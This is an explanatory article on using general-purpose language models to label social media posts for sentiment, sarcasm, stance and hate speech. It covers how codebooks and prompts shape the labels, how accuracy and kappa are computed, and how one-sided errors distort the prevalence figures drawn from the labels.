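# Labelling social media sentiment with general-purpose language models: errors on sarcasm, stance and group-targeted abuse, and how to validate the labels

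## Sentiment labels and how a language model assigns them

Sentiment analysis is the task of deciding whether a text expresses a positive, negative or neutral attitude. A sentiment dataset is a collection of texts, often product reviews or social media posts, each labelled with its attitude. Companies use these datasets to follow what customers think of their products, and social scientists use them to study how people talk about parties, policies and events. For a long time the labels came from people (research assistants, or workers paid by the item on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk) or from classifiers trained on human labels. Since 2023 researchers have increasingly used large language models (LLMs), general-purpose systems such as GPT, Claude and Gemini that follow written instructions. An LLM labeller is an LLM that labels posts using a fixed prompt and fixed settings.

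Some projects use an LLM's labels as training data. The LLM labels, say, ten thousand posts, and a smaller classifier trained on those labels then labels millions more at low cost. Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, suggests this approach for very large collections, where the fees of a commercial model still add up. Other projects measure opinion directly from the LLM's labels, for instance by plotting the weekly share of posts that are negative about a bus company. A classifier trained on the labels learns the LLM's mistakes too, while in direct measurement those mistakes enter the published figure. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, warn that such mistakes can bias a statistical result even when the labels look highly accurate.

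### Five labels for one post

An annoyed commuter might post, "Another fare rise, brilliant. Exactly what this city needed." At least five different labels apply to this post.

| Label | Question | Answer for this post |
|---|---|---|
| Tone of wording | Are the words themselves positive or negative? | Positive |
| Intended sentiment | How does the author feel? | Negative |
| Sarcasm | Does the author mean the opposite of the words? | Yes |
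| Stance toward the fare rise | Is the author for it, against it or neither? | Against |
| Identity-targeted abuse | Does the post attack people because of a group they belong to? | No |

*Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) treats sentiment, sarcasm and stance as separate tasks for this reason. Stance needs a named target. The commuter is against the fare rise, but the post doesn't show whether they are for or against public transport. Labelling sarcasm requires a choice between intended sarcasm, as judged by the author, and perceived sarcasm, as judged by readers. In an invented example the two coincide because the inventor says so. On a real platform readers have only the text and any context that comes with it, and there is probably someone who thinks the buses need the money and would post the same words sincerely.

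A dataset with a single "sentiment" column can record only one of the first two answers, so someone has to choose between them at the start of labelling.

### From codebook to stored label

Labelling begins with a codebook, the written definitions and rules for assigning labels. A good codebook settles foreseeable confusions. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) studied tweets about content moderation, the screening of what users post. Its codebook counts a tweet as relevant if it discusses moderation and as irrelevant if it is an example of moderated content, such as a Donald Trump tweet that Twitter had marked "disputed". For the fare post, the codebook has to specify whether the label reflects the wording or the writer's intention. Otherwise, a model that answers "positive" and a person who answers "negative" have both followed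 the instructions.

The researcher then turns the codebook into a prompt, the text sent to the model. Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, used a very short prompt consisting of a sentence giving the model the role of research assistant, five one-line category definitions, the post, and a request for only the label. The input averages about 295 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the output about 5. This is a zero-shot prompt because it contains no worked examples. A few-shot prompt adds some posts with their correct labels.

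Given the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Fang and colleagues present this as a giant version of logistic regression. The model condenses the input into a long list of numbers $\mathbf{h}$, each possible token $t_i$ has its own learned weights $\mathbf{w}_i$, and

$$P(t_i \mid \text{input}) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{h})}{\sum_j \exp(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{h})}$$

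A language model will probably label a post "negative" if it gives that word the highest probability. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one, and researchers usually set it at or near 0 for labelling. Even then, the model outputs the most likely continuation of the prompt, which may not be the correct label.

Small gaps in a prompt can greatly reduce a model's agreement with experts. In Fang and colleagues' example, a model scores how specific students' study goals are. With the first prompt, its scores for ten conversations agreed poorly with experts' scores (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.222, where 1 is perfect agreement). The model scored too high, and in its written explanations it credited goals for being measurable and actionable as well as specific. After several revisions of the prompt, alpha reached 0.894. The guide's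 example code uses Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, so the size of the improvement may differ for larger models. Fang and colleagues also advise testing the final prompt on labelled texts not used to revise it, because the best score among several prompts tried on the same texts is partly due to luck.

The list of allowed labels comes next. If it contains only "positive" and "negative", the model has to assign every post to one or the other. Törnberg deliberately forced a choice in a task about politicians' parties, telling the model to "just make your best guess" when a message held too little information. For sentiment, a "neutral" or "cannot tell" option is often more sensible, but the codebook then has to define it. Many providers also offer structured output, which restricts the response to a format the researcher specifies.

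Researchers then send the posts to the model in bulk. Some providers offer a discount to researchers who upload all requests as one file and wait for the results; Fang and colleagues cite half price and results within 24 hours at OpenAI. Putting many posts in one prompt also saves money, because the instructions are sent once per prompt instead of once per post. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested this with eight commercial models on 3,962 tweets. Six of the eight lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy with 100 tweets per prompt. The other two, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, lost 27 to 36 points when prompts contained the most tweets, and many of their responses to those prompts were unusable.

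Unusable responses have to be handled in parsing, the step in which a script reads the label from the model's text. Parsing is easy to get wrong because a model may write "two", or "this conversation scores a 2", where the script expects the digit. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, point out that a failed extraction goes unnoticed because it yields a wrong label instead of an error message. In their first pass, two models (Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.3) returned many empty answers because they had used up their token allowance on reasoning. A script can at least count the responses that match no allowed label, and rerun them. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested "decision models", a type of system new in September 2026 that can only return one of the listed options, with a probability for each. These gave no invalid answers in 23,703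 calls, but the commercial one, Jev, trailed the best LLM on 14 of 15 tasks.

Finally, the researcher stores each label with the raw response, the date and the configuration that produced it, meaning the exact model version, the prompt, the temperature and other settings, and the rule for turning outputs into labels. Providers change or withdraw models, sometimes without notice, so a label marked only "GPT" is close to impossible to reproduce a year later. For testing purposes, configurations that differ by even one sentence of the prompt count as different labellers.

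### Measuring agreement and error

Researchers test a configuration by comparing its labels with reference labels, which usually come from people. They treat the reference labels as correct, but this is a working assumption. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) stresses that a mismatch may mean that the model is wrong, that the human label is wrong, or that the text and the coding rule allow more than one defensible reading.

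Suppose an LLM labeller sorts 1,000 posts into sarcastic and not sarcastic, with these invented results:

| | LLM: sarcastic | LLM: not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: sarcastic | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Reference: not sarcastic | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all posts with the right label, here (60 + 870) / 1,000 = 93%. The other measures take the table apart:

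- Prevalence is the share of posts that belong to the class: 100 / 1,000 = 10%.
- The miss rate is the share of truly sarcastic posts that do not get the label: 40 / 100 = 40%. Papers also call it the false-negative rate or, for abuse, the false benign rate.
- Recall is the other side of the miss rate: 60 / 100 = 60%.
- The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of non-sarcastic posts that wrongly get the label: 30 / 900 = 3.3%.
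- Precision is the share of posts labelled sarcastic that really are: 60 / 90 = 67%.

A third of the posts labelled sarcastic are not sarcastic, even though the false-alarm rate is only 3.3%. Non-sarcastic posts outnumber sarcastic ones nine to one, so mislabelling 3.3% of them produces about 30 false alarms alongside the 60 correct labels.

The F1 score combines precision and recall for one class as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0.63 for the sarcastic class and 0.96 for the non-sarcastic class. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, about 0.80, so it gives the 100 sarcastic posts as much weight as the 900 others.

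Cohen's kappa asks how much of the agreement exceeds chance. The reference calls 10% of posts sarcastic and the LLM calls 9% sarcastic. Two labellers who handed out the label at those rates without reading anything would still agree on 0.10 × 0.09 + 0.90 × 0.91 = 82.8% of posts. Kappa is the agreement above that level, divided by the most that was possible above it:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.930 - 0.828}{1 - 0.828} \approx 0.59$$

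Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to more than two labellers, missing labels and ordered scales such as "very negative" to "very positive". Fang and colleagues would reserve plain accuracy for datasets whose classes are about equally common. For other datasets, they recommend reporting kappa with precision and recall for each class.

### Why the practice spread

Labelling with a language model is slightly older than ChatGPT. Haman recounts that Wang and colleagues used GPT-3 labels as training data in 2021, cutting labelling budgets by 50 to 96 percent. Two results from spring 2023 made the practice popular.

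Gilardi and colleagues had ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and Mechanical Turk crowd workers label 6,183 tweets and news articles using the same codebook, then compared both sets of labels with those of trained political science students. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers' on average, and each of its labels cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the crowd workers' price. Two runs of ChatGPT at low temperature gave the same label 97% of the time, compared with 79% for pairs of trained annotators and 56% for pairs of crowd workers.

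People have often read too much into these numbers. The 97% measures repeatability, so it counts repeated mistakes as agreement. The accuracy figures count only texts on which both trained annotators agreed, which removes many of the hard cases. Accuracy also varied between samples. When judging whether a tweet was relevant to content moderation, ChatGPT scored 70% on tweets from 2020 and 2021 but 59% on tweets from January 2023. In the later sample, it had trouble with tweets about the suspension of particular users, which the prompt's examples did not cover. The tasks were relevance, topic, stance and framing, and did not include sentiment. The better early evidence on sentiment is *How to Train Your Stochastic Parrot* (Ornstein, Blasingame and Truscott, 2025), which found few-shot prompts comparable to expert and crowd coding on political texts, sentiment included, at a fraction of the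 cost.

The other result came from Törnberg (2023), *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages*, which tested whether a US senator's party, Democrat or Republican, could be guessed from a single tweet. The senator's party is a matter of record, so a model can score higher than the experts. In the published version, which covers 11 countries, GPT-4 (the March 2023 version) got 93.4% of 500 US tweets right. Three researchers with doctorates averaged 83.0%, or 86.0% by majority vote, and the most common answer among ten crowd workers was right 85.4% of the time. BERT, a smaller model trained on 10,000 labelled messages, got 80.8% right.

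A politician's party is different from the sentiment of a post. One tweet in the set praised Down Syndrome Awareness Month. Most of the human coders guessed that a Democrat wrote it, while GPT-4 correctly answered Republican and, when asked why, cited the party's anti-abortion position. That shows impressive knowledge of who tends to write such tweets, but the tweet would be just as positive from a Democrat. The sample was also relatively easy to label, with equal numbers from each party and no replies or very short messages. Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2023) got weaker results in *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?*, where ChatGPT was uneven on tweets from US news media and classifiers trained on human labels did better.

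All of these models are now outdated. In September 2026, Ibrahim and Zaki paid between $0.04 and $7.90 per 1,000 items across 19 current LLMs, or about $43 to $7,900 per million. Some of the items were whole conversations or documents, so short posts should cost less. According to Haman, several good low-cost models cost a few dollars per 50,000 posts. The best-known models are not always cheaper per label than ChatGPT was in 2023, but the low-cost ones are a small fraction of that price.

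Accuracy has also risen. Pipal and colleagues reused tweets from the Gilardi project and had six models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba label whether each tweet was relevant to content moderation. All six stayed above 83% accuracy, even with 1,000 tweets in one prompt. The comparison with ChatGPT's 70% is rough, because the newer study's prompts included examples and the sample was not identical. Ibrahim and Zaki reran 18 social science labelling tasks on which other researchers had tested GPT-4 in 2023. The best 2026 model beat GPT-4's old score on 16 of them. The two scored nearly the same on stance.

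Yet RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019 that the earlier researchers had trained on human labels for each task, beat the best 2026 LLM on 9 of the 17 tasks for which both had scores. On emotion, the task closest to sentiment, it led by 71.6 to 61.9 in macro-F1 (on a scale of 100). Törnberg's explanation for such results is that a classifier trained on labels from the same coders who labelled the test set also learns their errors and scores higher by repeating them. That could account for part of the gap. But the classifier also learns how those coders applied the categories in practice, which a one-paragraph prompt may not convey, and a score against human labels cannot separate the two effects.

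## Errors that lean one way, and why accuracy does not reveal them

The hypothetical sarcasm labeller above got 70 of 1,000 posts wrong, with 40 misses and 30 false alarms. Its labels therefore put the share of sarcastic posts at 9%, when the true share was 10%. If all 70 errors had been misses, the measured share would have been 3%, and if all had been false alarms, it would have been 17%. Accuracy is 93% in all three cases.

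Fang and colleagues divide labelling errors into random and systematic ones. Random errors come from ambiguous texts, inconsistent annotators or chance in the model's output, and they scatter unpredictably. Systematic errors depart from the intended meaning in a consistent direction, for example when an LLM gives higher scores than people do or does worse on a particular style of writing. Labelling more posts does not reduce systematic errors.

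### From error rates to a percentage

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a post is hate speech, and a collection of $N$ posts. Let $\pi$ be the true prevalence, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The collection contains $\pi N$ hateful posts, and the labeller finds $\pi N(1-m)$ of them. The other $(1-\pi)N$ posts add $(1-\pi)Nf$ false alarms. Dividing the total by $N$ gives the labelled prevalence:

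$$\hat{\pi} = \pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f$$

For the sarcasm labeller, this is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.033 = 9%. Subtracting the true prevalence leaves the error in the percentage:

$$\hat{\pi} - \pi = (1-\pi)f - \pi m$$

The share of wrong labels, which is one minus accuracy, is the sum of the same two terms, $(1-\pi)f + \pi m$, while the error in the percentage is the difference between them. A labeller with 93% accuracy can therefore give a percentage anywhere from 7 percentage points too low to 7 too high.

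Even random errors can lean one way. Suppose a labeller mislabels a random 5% of posts, whatever their class. If half the posts belong to the class being measured, the errors cancel out. If only 10% do, the labeller puts 14% in the class, because it wrongly adds nine times as many posts as it wrongly leaves out.

For very rare classes, false alarms matter far more than misses. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses LLM labels to make daily estimates of the share of views that go to content breaking its rules, and gives the same formula. If the true share is 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means that about half of all detections are false. Even if the labels also miss 10% of violations, the estimate is still about 90% too high. Pinterest tunes its prompts mainly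 to keep false alarms down, because they can multiply an estimate many times over, while misses can at worst reduce it to zero.

F1 and kappa can hide the same problem. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of bias against homeless people, uses the term "label prevalence shift" for cases where a model's positive labels partly overlap with human labels but are far too many or too few. The study also reports the gap in prevalence, because its municipal partners care whether a monitoring tool overstates local opposition.

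### An audit of three small models

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, measured error rates and prevalence for three open-weight models: Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They date from 2023 and 2024 and have about 7 billion parameters each, which is tiny by current standards. The texts came from TweetEval, a standard collection of human-labelled tweets. They covered six tasks (hate speech, offensive language, stance on abortion, sentiment, emotion and irony) with 280 to 860 tweets per task. Each model labelled every tweet at temperature 0 under four prompts:

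- The neutral prompt contained only the task and the allowed labels.
- The safety prompt also told the model that it was a responsible assistant committed to safety, fairness and avoiding harm.
- The depersonalised prompt described the model as a deterministic text-classification function.
- The reasoning prompt let the model think briefly before it gave a label.

The table gives the labelled prevalence, in percent, for the two tasks with the largest reported distortions. The true prevalence is 43.0% for hate speech and 67.5% for opposition to abortion.

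| Prompt | Hate speech: Zephyr | Hate speech: Mistral | Hate speech: Qwen | Opposition: Zephyr | Opposition: Mistral | Opposition: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 43.0 | 75.2 | 70.6 | 27.9 | 43.9 | 43.9 |
| Safety | 40.4 | 70.0 | 68.6 | 25.0 | 37.1 | 46.1 |
| Depersonalised | 36.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 28.2 | 38.2 | 47.1 |
| Reasoning | 47.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 29.6 | 53.9 | 40.7 |

Under the neutral prompt, Zephyr's hate speech labels gave exactly the right prevalence. Yet its miss rate was 0.316 and its false-alarm rate was 0.239. The formula shows how both can be true:

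$$0.43 \times 0.684 + 0.57 \times 0.239 = 0.294 + 0.136 = 0.430$$

At these rates, a sample of 500 tweets would include 68 missed hateful tweets and 68 harmless tweets labelled as hate. These errors cancel in the total number of tweets labelled as hate, but 27% of the labels are wrong. Mistral missed only 5.1% of the hateful tweets but flagged 60.4% of the harmless ones, so it labelled 0.43 × 0.949 + 0.57 × 0.604 = 75.2% of all tweets as hate, which again matches the table.

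Zephyr's perfect score was luck and would not hold in another collection. With the same error rates, Zephyr would label 26% of posts as hate speech in a collection where the true share is 5%, and about 60% where it is 80%. A real rise of 10 percentage points would appear as a rise of about 4.5. The error rates would probably change too, since ordinary posts are likely to be easier to tell from hate speech than the harmless tweets in a hate speech benchmark.

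Of the 280 tweets about abortion, 67.5% are against it, 16.4% are in favour and 16.1% take no position. Under the neutral prompt, the models labelled between 27.9% (Zephyr) and 43.9% (Mistral and Qwen) as against, and they labelled many of the opposing tweets they missed as "none". Even if all of Zephyr's "against" labels were correct, it must have missed at least 59% of the opposing tweets. A researcher relying on Zephyr would describe a heavily one-sided set of tweets as divided. Macro-F1 is a poor guide to the size of this distortion, since Mistral and Qwen labelled the same share as against but had macro-F1 scores of 0.650 and 0.554.

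Kotte sorts the failures into three patterns:

- Leniency is a reluctance to apply a harsh label, which produces many misses and few false alarms. Zephyr missed 72.9% of offensive tweets and flagged only 3.1% of inoffensive ones.
- Overcorrection is the reverse, as with Mistral and Qwen on hate speech.
- Neutrality bias is a drift from a clear position toward the neutral label. All three models showed it on abortion, under all four prompts.

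The direction of error depends on both the model and the task. Mistral flagged most of the harmless tweets in the hate speech task, but on offensive language its miss rate (31.2%) was higher than its false-alarm rate (16.5%).

### Why no prompt fixed all three

The models erred in different directions, so a prompt that pushed them all the same way could not help them all. The safety and depersonalised prompts lowered the share of tweets labelled as hate for every model, which brought Mistral and Qwen a little closer to the true share but moved Zephyr further from it. On abortion, the same two prompts raised Qwen's figure for opposition and lowered Mistral's.

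The reasoning prompt helped most, but unevenly. It brought Mistral's figure for opposition up to 53.9%, still 13.6 points too low, and made Qwen's worse. On hate speech, it reduced Zephyr's miss rate from 0.316 to 0.202, and the formula implies that the false-alarm rate also fell slightly, to about 0.22. The labels improved, but Zephyr's prevalence estimate got worse, rising from 43.0% to 47.0%, because the two kinds of mistake no longer cancelled out. Choosing between the prompts by prevalence alone would therefore have meant keeping the one that produced less accurate labels.

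The choice of prompt also gives researchers a lot of unintended freedom. Mistral's figure for opposition differed by 16.8 points between the safety prompt and the reasoning prompt, and either prompt would look reasonable in a methods section.

Kotte's proposed explanation is social desirability, the survey researcher's term for giving the answer that looks good. Alignment training, in which developers train a model toward preferred responses, might make one model label too few tweets as offensive and another too many. Kotte acknowledges that the audit can't isolate this cause, because the three models also differ in their base models and training data. A cleaner test would compare versions of one model before and after alignment training. A simpler possible explanation for the abortion result is that a small model may miss positions that tweets only imply. That result comes from one topic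 and one platform, so it is weak evidence about political posts in general.

### Whether larger and newer models do the same

Some recent models still overcorrect by labelling too many comments toxic. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, used Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 to label comments on news sites. Haiku labelled 22% of them toxic and Sonnet 27%, compared with about 7.5% for the majority vote of crowd raters. Much of the excess involved comments that address someone directly. Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a "you" and 51% of those with four or more, while a single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Because replies use "you" more often, Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising deeper in a thread, whereas the crowd's labels showed a slight fall. None of the prompts tested removed this false trend, and an instruction that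 addressing someone is not in itself toxic made it stronger.

The direction of the error depended on the question, however. When asked about hate speech, Haiku flagged fewer posts than the human annotators: 14.8% against 23.6% in a set of Reddit conversations, and 41.0% against 43.3% in a set from the social network Gab. Its false-alarm rates were 5.8% on Reddit and 12.6% on Gab, which by the formula imply miss rates of about 56% and 22%. So Haiku overcorrects on toxicity but flags too little hate speech on Reddit. On Gab, its false alarms nearly offset its misses, as Zephyr's did, so the total is almost right even though Haiku missed more than a fifth of the hateful posts. The annotators had read whole conversations, which may account for some of the misses.

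*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) also suggests overcorrection. It used GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, to relabel texts that other language models had written. GPT-5-mini changed the labels of 748 texts from non-hate to hate and 270 from hate to non-hate.

False alarms can also be concentrated in one topic, where they barely affect an overall score. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained classifiers on LLM labels of TikTok comments about immigration. Only about 11 test comments (about 1%) were on border control, but they drew four to five times their share of the false alarms, compared with 2.4 times for a classifier trained on human labels. Leaving the topic out changed macro-F1 by at most 0.004. The ratios are rough because there were so few comments, but a study of opinion on border control would depend on these labels. *Same Sentence, Different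 Construct* (2026) found that current models' error rates on hate speech can also differ according to the group a post is about.

It is unclear whether large models still lean towards "neutral" when labelling stance. Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 2,584 examples from Chinese conversations, with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.6 confused "favor" with "against" only 35 times, and Sonnet 5 did so 101 times. Each also made just over 600 errors involving "neutral", which made up 95% of GPT-5.6's errors and 86% of Sonnet 5's. But these counts combine clear positions labelled neutral with neutral posts labelled as taking a side, so they are consistent with a strong lean towards neutral, a strong lean away from it, or neither.

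Using a larger model does not seem to be enough to fix these errors. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar, 2026) compared 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments and found that larger ones were not reliably better at labelling hate speech. The newest of those models date from around the start of 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

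### Collapse onto a default label

Codebooks often tell the labeller what to do when a post is unclear. If the instruction is to choose "neutral" or "no", a cautious labeller can give nearly every post that label.

Pramanik, Antu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSoc-4D*, observed this in more than 58,000 Bengali comments from Facebook, X, YouTube, TikTok, Likee and Instagram. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok each labelled a quarter of the comments, and all four labelled a shared 20% sample. They labelled each comment's topic and sentiment, and answered yes or no to whether it was hateful and whether it was sarcastic. The instructions said to label unclear comments "Other", "Neutral", "No" and "No", and the prompt also asked the chatbots to prioritise neutral labels where appropriate. In the resulting dataset, 65.3% of comments were labelled neutral, 95.4% not hateful and 96.4% not sarcastic.

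These shares could reflect what people post, so the researchers had human annotators label 500 of the comments using the same guidelines. The table shows how many comments received each label.

| Label | People | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 46 | 26 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Negative | 90 | 231 | 23 | 29 | 19 |
| Positive | 94 | 96 | 31 | 11 | 11 |
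| Neutral | 316 | 173 | 446 | 460 | 470 |

ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok flagged between a fifth and a quarter as many hateful comments as people did, and Gemini flagged almost no sarcasm. The paper's headline figures, that the chatbots missed 79% of hateful and 75% of sarcastic comments, don't match these counts. They appear to be based on differences between the human and chatbot totals, but in this table the average shortfalls are 70% and 61%. The true miss rates are at least that high on average, because some of the comments the chatbots flagged may have been the wrong ones. For the same reason, the fact that Claude flagged 33 comments as sarcastic is not evidence that it flagged the right ones.

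Pramanik and colleagues blame the default rule, and it probably contributed. But the human annotators had the same rule and used the default labels much less than three of the chatbots did. Claude had it too, and labelled more than twice as many comments negative as people did. The study had no condition without the rule, so it can't separate the rule's effect from the models' own tendency to choose the default labels. The chatbots also received the comments as a spreadsheet to fill in, which may have encouraged shortcuts.

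Rare classes are affected most because a labeller can miss them and lose almost no accuracy. Labelling all 500 comments "not sarcastic" would give 93% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.48, which makes the failure easier to see. The researchers also trained classifiers on the chatbots' labels. The three they tested for sarcasm against the human labels scored 93% to 94% in accuracy and 0.48 in macro-F1, about what a classifier would score if it never found any sarcasm.

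Comparing several LLMs with each other does not reveal errors that lean one way. On the shared sample, all four chatbots agreed on "not sarcastic" for about 96% of the comments, but they never all agreed that a comment was sarcastic. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was −0.001, so their agreement on sarcasm was no better than chance.

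## Sarcasm and irony

Irony is a gap between what people say and what they mean, which they expect their audience to notice. Sarcasm is a cutting form of irony. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2020) describes it as a mismatch between literal and intended meaning that distances the speaker from an earlier claim or expectation, often with contempt. A commuter who sarcastically calls a fare rise "brilliant" is mocking the idea that anyone could welcome it.

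Research on labelling tends to use "sarcasm" to cover irony and related forms such as satire and exaggeration. When a linguist sorted the 777 sarcastic tweets that Oprea and Magdy collected, only 324 were sarcasm in the narrow sense, meaning that they contradict the facts and criticise someone. Another 245 were irony without an obvious target, and the remaining 208 were satire, exaggeration, understatement or rhetorical questions.

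Many of these tweets have the same sentiment label whether or not they are read literally. One tweet in the collection complains that the worst part of giving up cigarettes is meeting old classmates at a vape shop, which is an exaggeration but a complaint either way. A literal reading reverses the label only when the words express the opposite of the writer's attitude. Praise meant as blame is the familiar case, but insults can also be affectionate, as in "What a useless friend, driving two hours to bring me soup."

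### What a literal reading does to the totals

In an invented set of 1,000 posts about a bus company, 400 are positive, 300 are neutral and 300 are negative. Of the negative posts, 100 are sarcastic complaints that use positive words. An LLM takes 40 of these literally and labels them positive, but labels every other post correctly.

| | True share | Labelled share |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 40% | 44% |
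| Neutral | 30% | 30% |
| Negative | 30% | 26% |

The negative share falls by 0.10 × 0.40 = 4 percentage points and the positive share rises by the same amount, so the positive share's lead over the negative share grows from 10 points to 18. The labels are 96% accurate.

The error also grows when sarcasm becomes more common. Suppose that during a strike sarcastic complaints double from 10% to 20% of posts, while plain complaints stay at 20%. The true negative share rises from 30% to 40%, but the share measured from the LLM's labels rises only from 26% to 32%.

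If the LLM also mistook 40 sincere positive posts for sarcasm, the totals would be exactly right, as they were by chance with Zephyr's hate speech labels.

### What authors mean and what readers see

The person who wrote a post can give the correct sarcasm label for it. Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets of their own. The users also had to explain why the sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and rephrase it plainly. Three crowd workers then labelled each tweet in a test set, and the majority label was used as the readers' judgement.

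| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 | 87 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 | 372 |
| Total | 111 | 348 | 459 |

Readers missed 26 of the 87 tweets that their authors meant sarcastically, or 30%. Of the 111 tweets they took for sarcasm, 50 were not meant that way. Authors and readers gave the same label to 383 of the 459 tweets (83.4%), but at these rates of sarcasm they would agree on 66.0% by chance, so

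$$\kappa = \frac{0.834 - 0.660}{1 - 0.660} \approx 0.51$$

Individual readers agreed with each other even less, with pairwise kappas between 0.36 and 0.39. Taking the majority vote of three probably removed some of their quirks.

An LLM that perfectly matched either the authors' or the readers' labels would therefore get a kappa of only 0.51 against the other set. That score wouldn't be a sign of a poor model, and a researcher can't interpret it without knowing whose labels the test set contains. Intended sarcasm is the right target for a study of what people think of the buses, while perceived sarcasm matters more for how a post will be received, for instance whether readers will take it as an insult.

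A model that sees only the text could still score above 0.51, because it may pick up cues that three crowd workers overlook, as GPT-4 seems to have done with the senators' tweets. But some posts contain almost no cues. In one iSarcasm tweet, a fan thanks a writer for being so entertaining at a book signing, and only the fan's explanation reveals that the writer had berated them there. Even a better model couldn't reliably detect that kind of sarcasm from the text alone.

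The survey's design also makes sarcasm much more common in this test set than it is likely to be in an ordinary collection. If only 5% of posts were sarcastic and readers made errors at the same rates, they would label about 16% as sarcastic, and nearly four in five of those labels would be wrong.

To avoid judging intention, researchers building older datasets counted a tweet as sarcastic if its author had added #sarcasm, then removed the tag before testing a classifier. In one such collection, human annotators judged 486 of 831 tagged tweets (58%) not sarcastic without the tag. Perhaps people add the tag when the words alone don't make the sarcasm clear. Some people also use it to talk about sarcasm. None of the tweets in iSarcasm had one of the usual tags, and classifiers built for the older collections did badly on it. The best of them had reached an F1 of 0.874 on hashtag data but scored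 0.364 on iSarcasm, compared with 0.616 for human readers. These were small neural networks from before the LLM era, but a high score on hashtag data may overstate how well any model detects sarcasm in untagged tweets.

### Low agreement among people and among LLMs

People also disagree about how sarcastic a sentence sounds. Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, asked 33 people, most of them European academics, to rate 100 short texts, 25 for each of four qualities, on five-point scales. Eight LLM variants rated the same texts in August 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8×7B, and GPT-4o with two different prompts. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha within each group.

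| Quality | People | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Emotional intensity | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Political leaning | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Sarcasm | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Sentiment and sarcasm were rated on different texts, so the results don't show that sentiment is easy and sarcasm nearly hopeless. The sentiment texts were blunt product and restaurant reviews, such as "I hate everything about this product." Nobody rated the sentiment of the sarcastic sentences, where a sentiment labeller would have trouble, so the 0.95 doesn't indicate how much agreement to expect on posts like the commuter's.

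The alpha of 0.25 may also exaggerate the disagreement. Alpha compares the differences between raters with the spread of all the ratings, and the sarcasm ratings were bunched together. Llama 3.1 gave an average of 4.11 with a standard deviation of only 0.31, so it must have rated nearly every sentence a 4. Raters who all consider a set of sentences sarcastic, but differ over whether each is a 4 or a 5, can have a very low alpha. A yes-or-no question might have produced more agreement.

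Bojić and colleagues had each LLM rate the full set three times over three days. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when a model repeats its ratings. For sentiment it was at least 0.990 for every model. For sarcasm it was highest for GPT-3.5, at 0.837, but only 0.299 for GPT-4 and slightly below zero for Gemini. Ratings clustered in a narrow range also lower the correlation, but GPT-4's sarcasm ratings clearly contained a good deal of noise. The study also found no significant difference between the average sarcasm ratings of people (3.75) and LLMs (3.89), but this is weak evidence that they agree, because two raters can have the same average and disagree about every sentence.

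### GPT-4 against smaller trained models

The standard view in 2024 was that LLMs lagged behind older methods on sarcasm. *SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 LLMs on six collections of tweets and forum posts, alongside smaller models trained on human or hashtag labels from the same collections. RoBERTa, one of the smaller models, averaged an F1 of 72.5 out of 100. GPT-4 Turbo, the best LLM, averaged 64.5 with no examples in the prompt and 68.4 with two.

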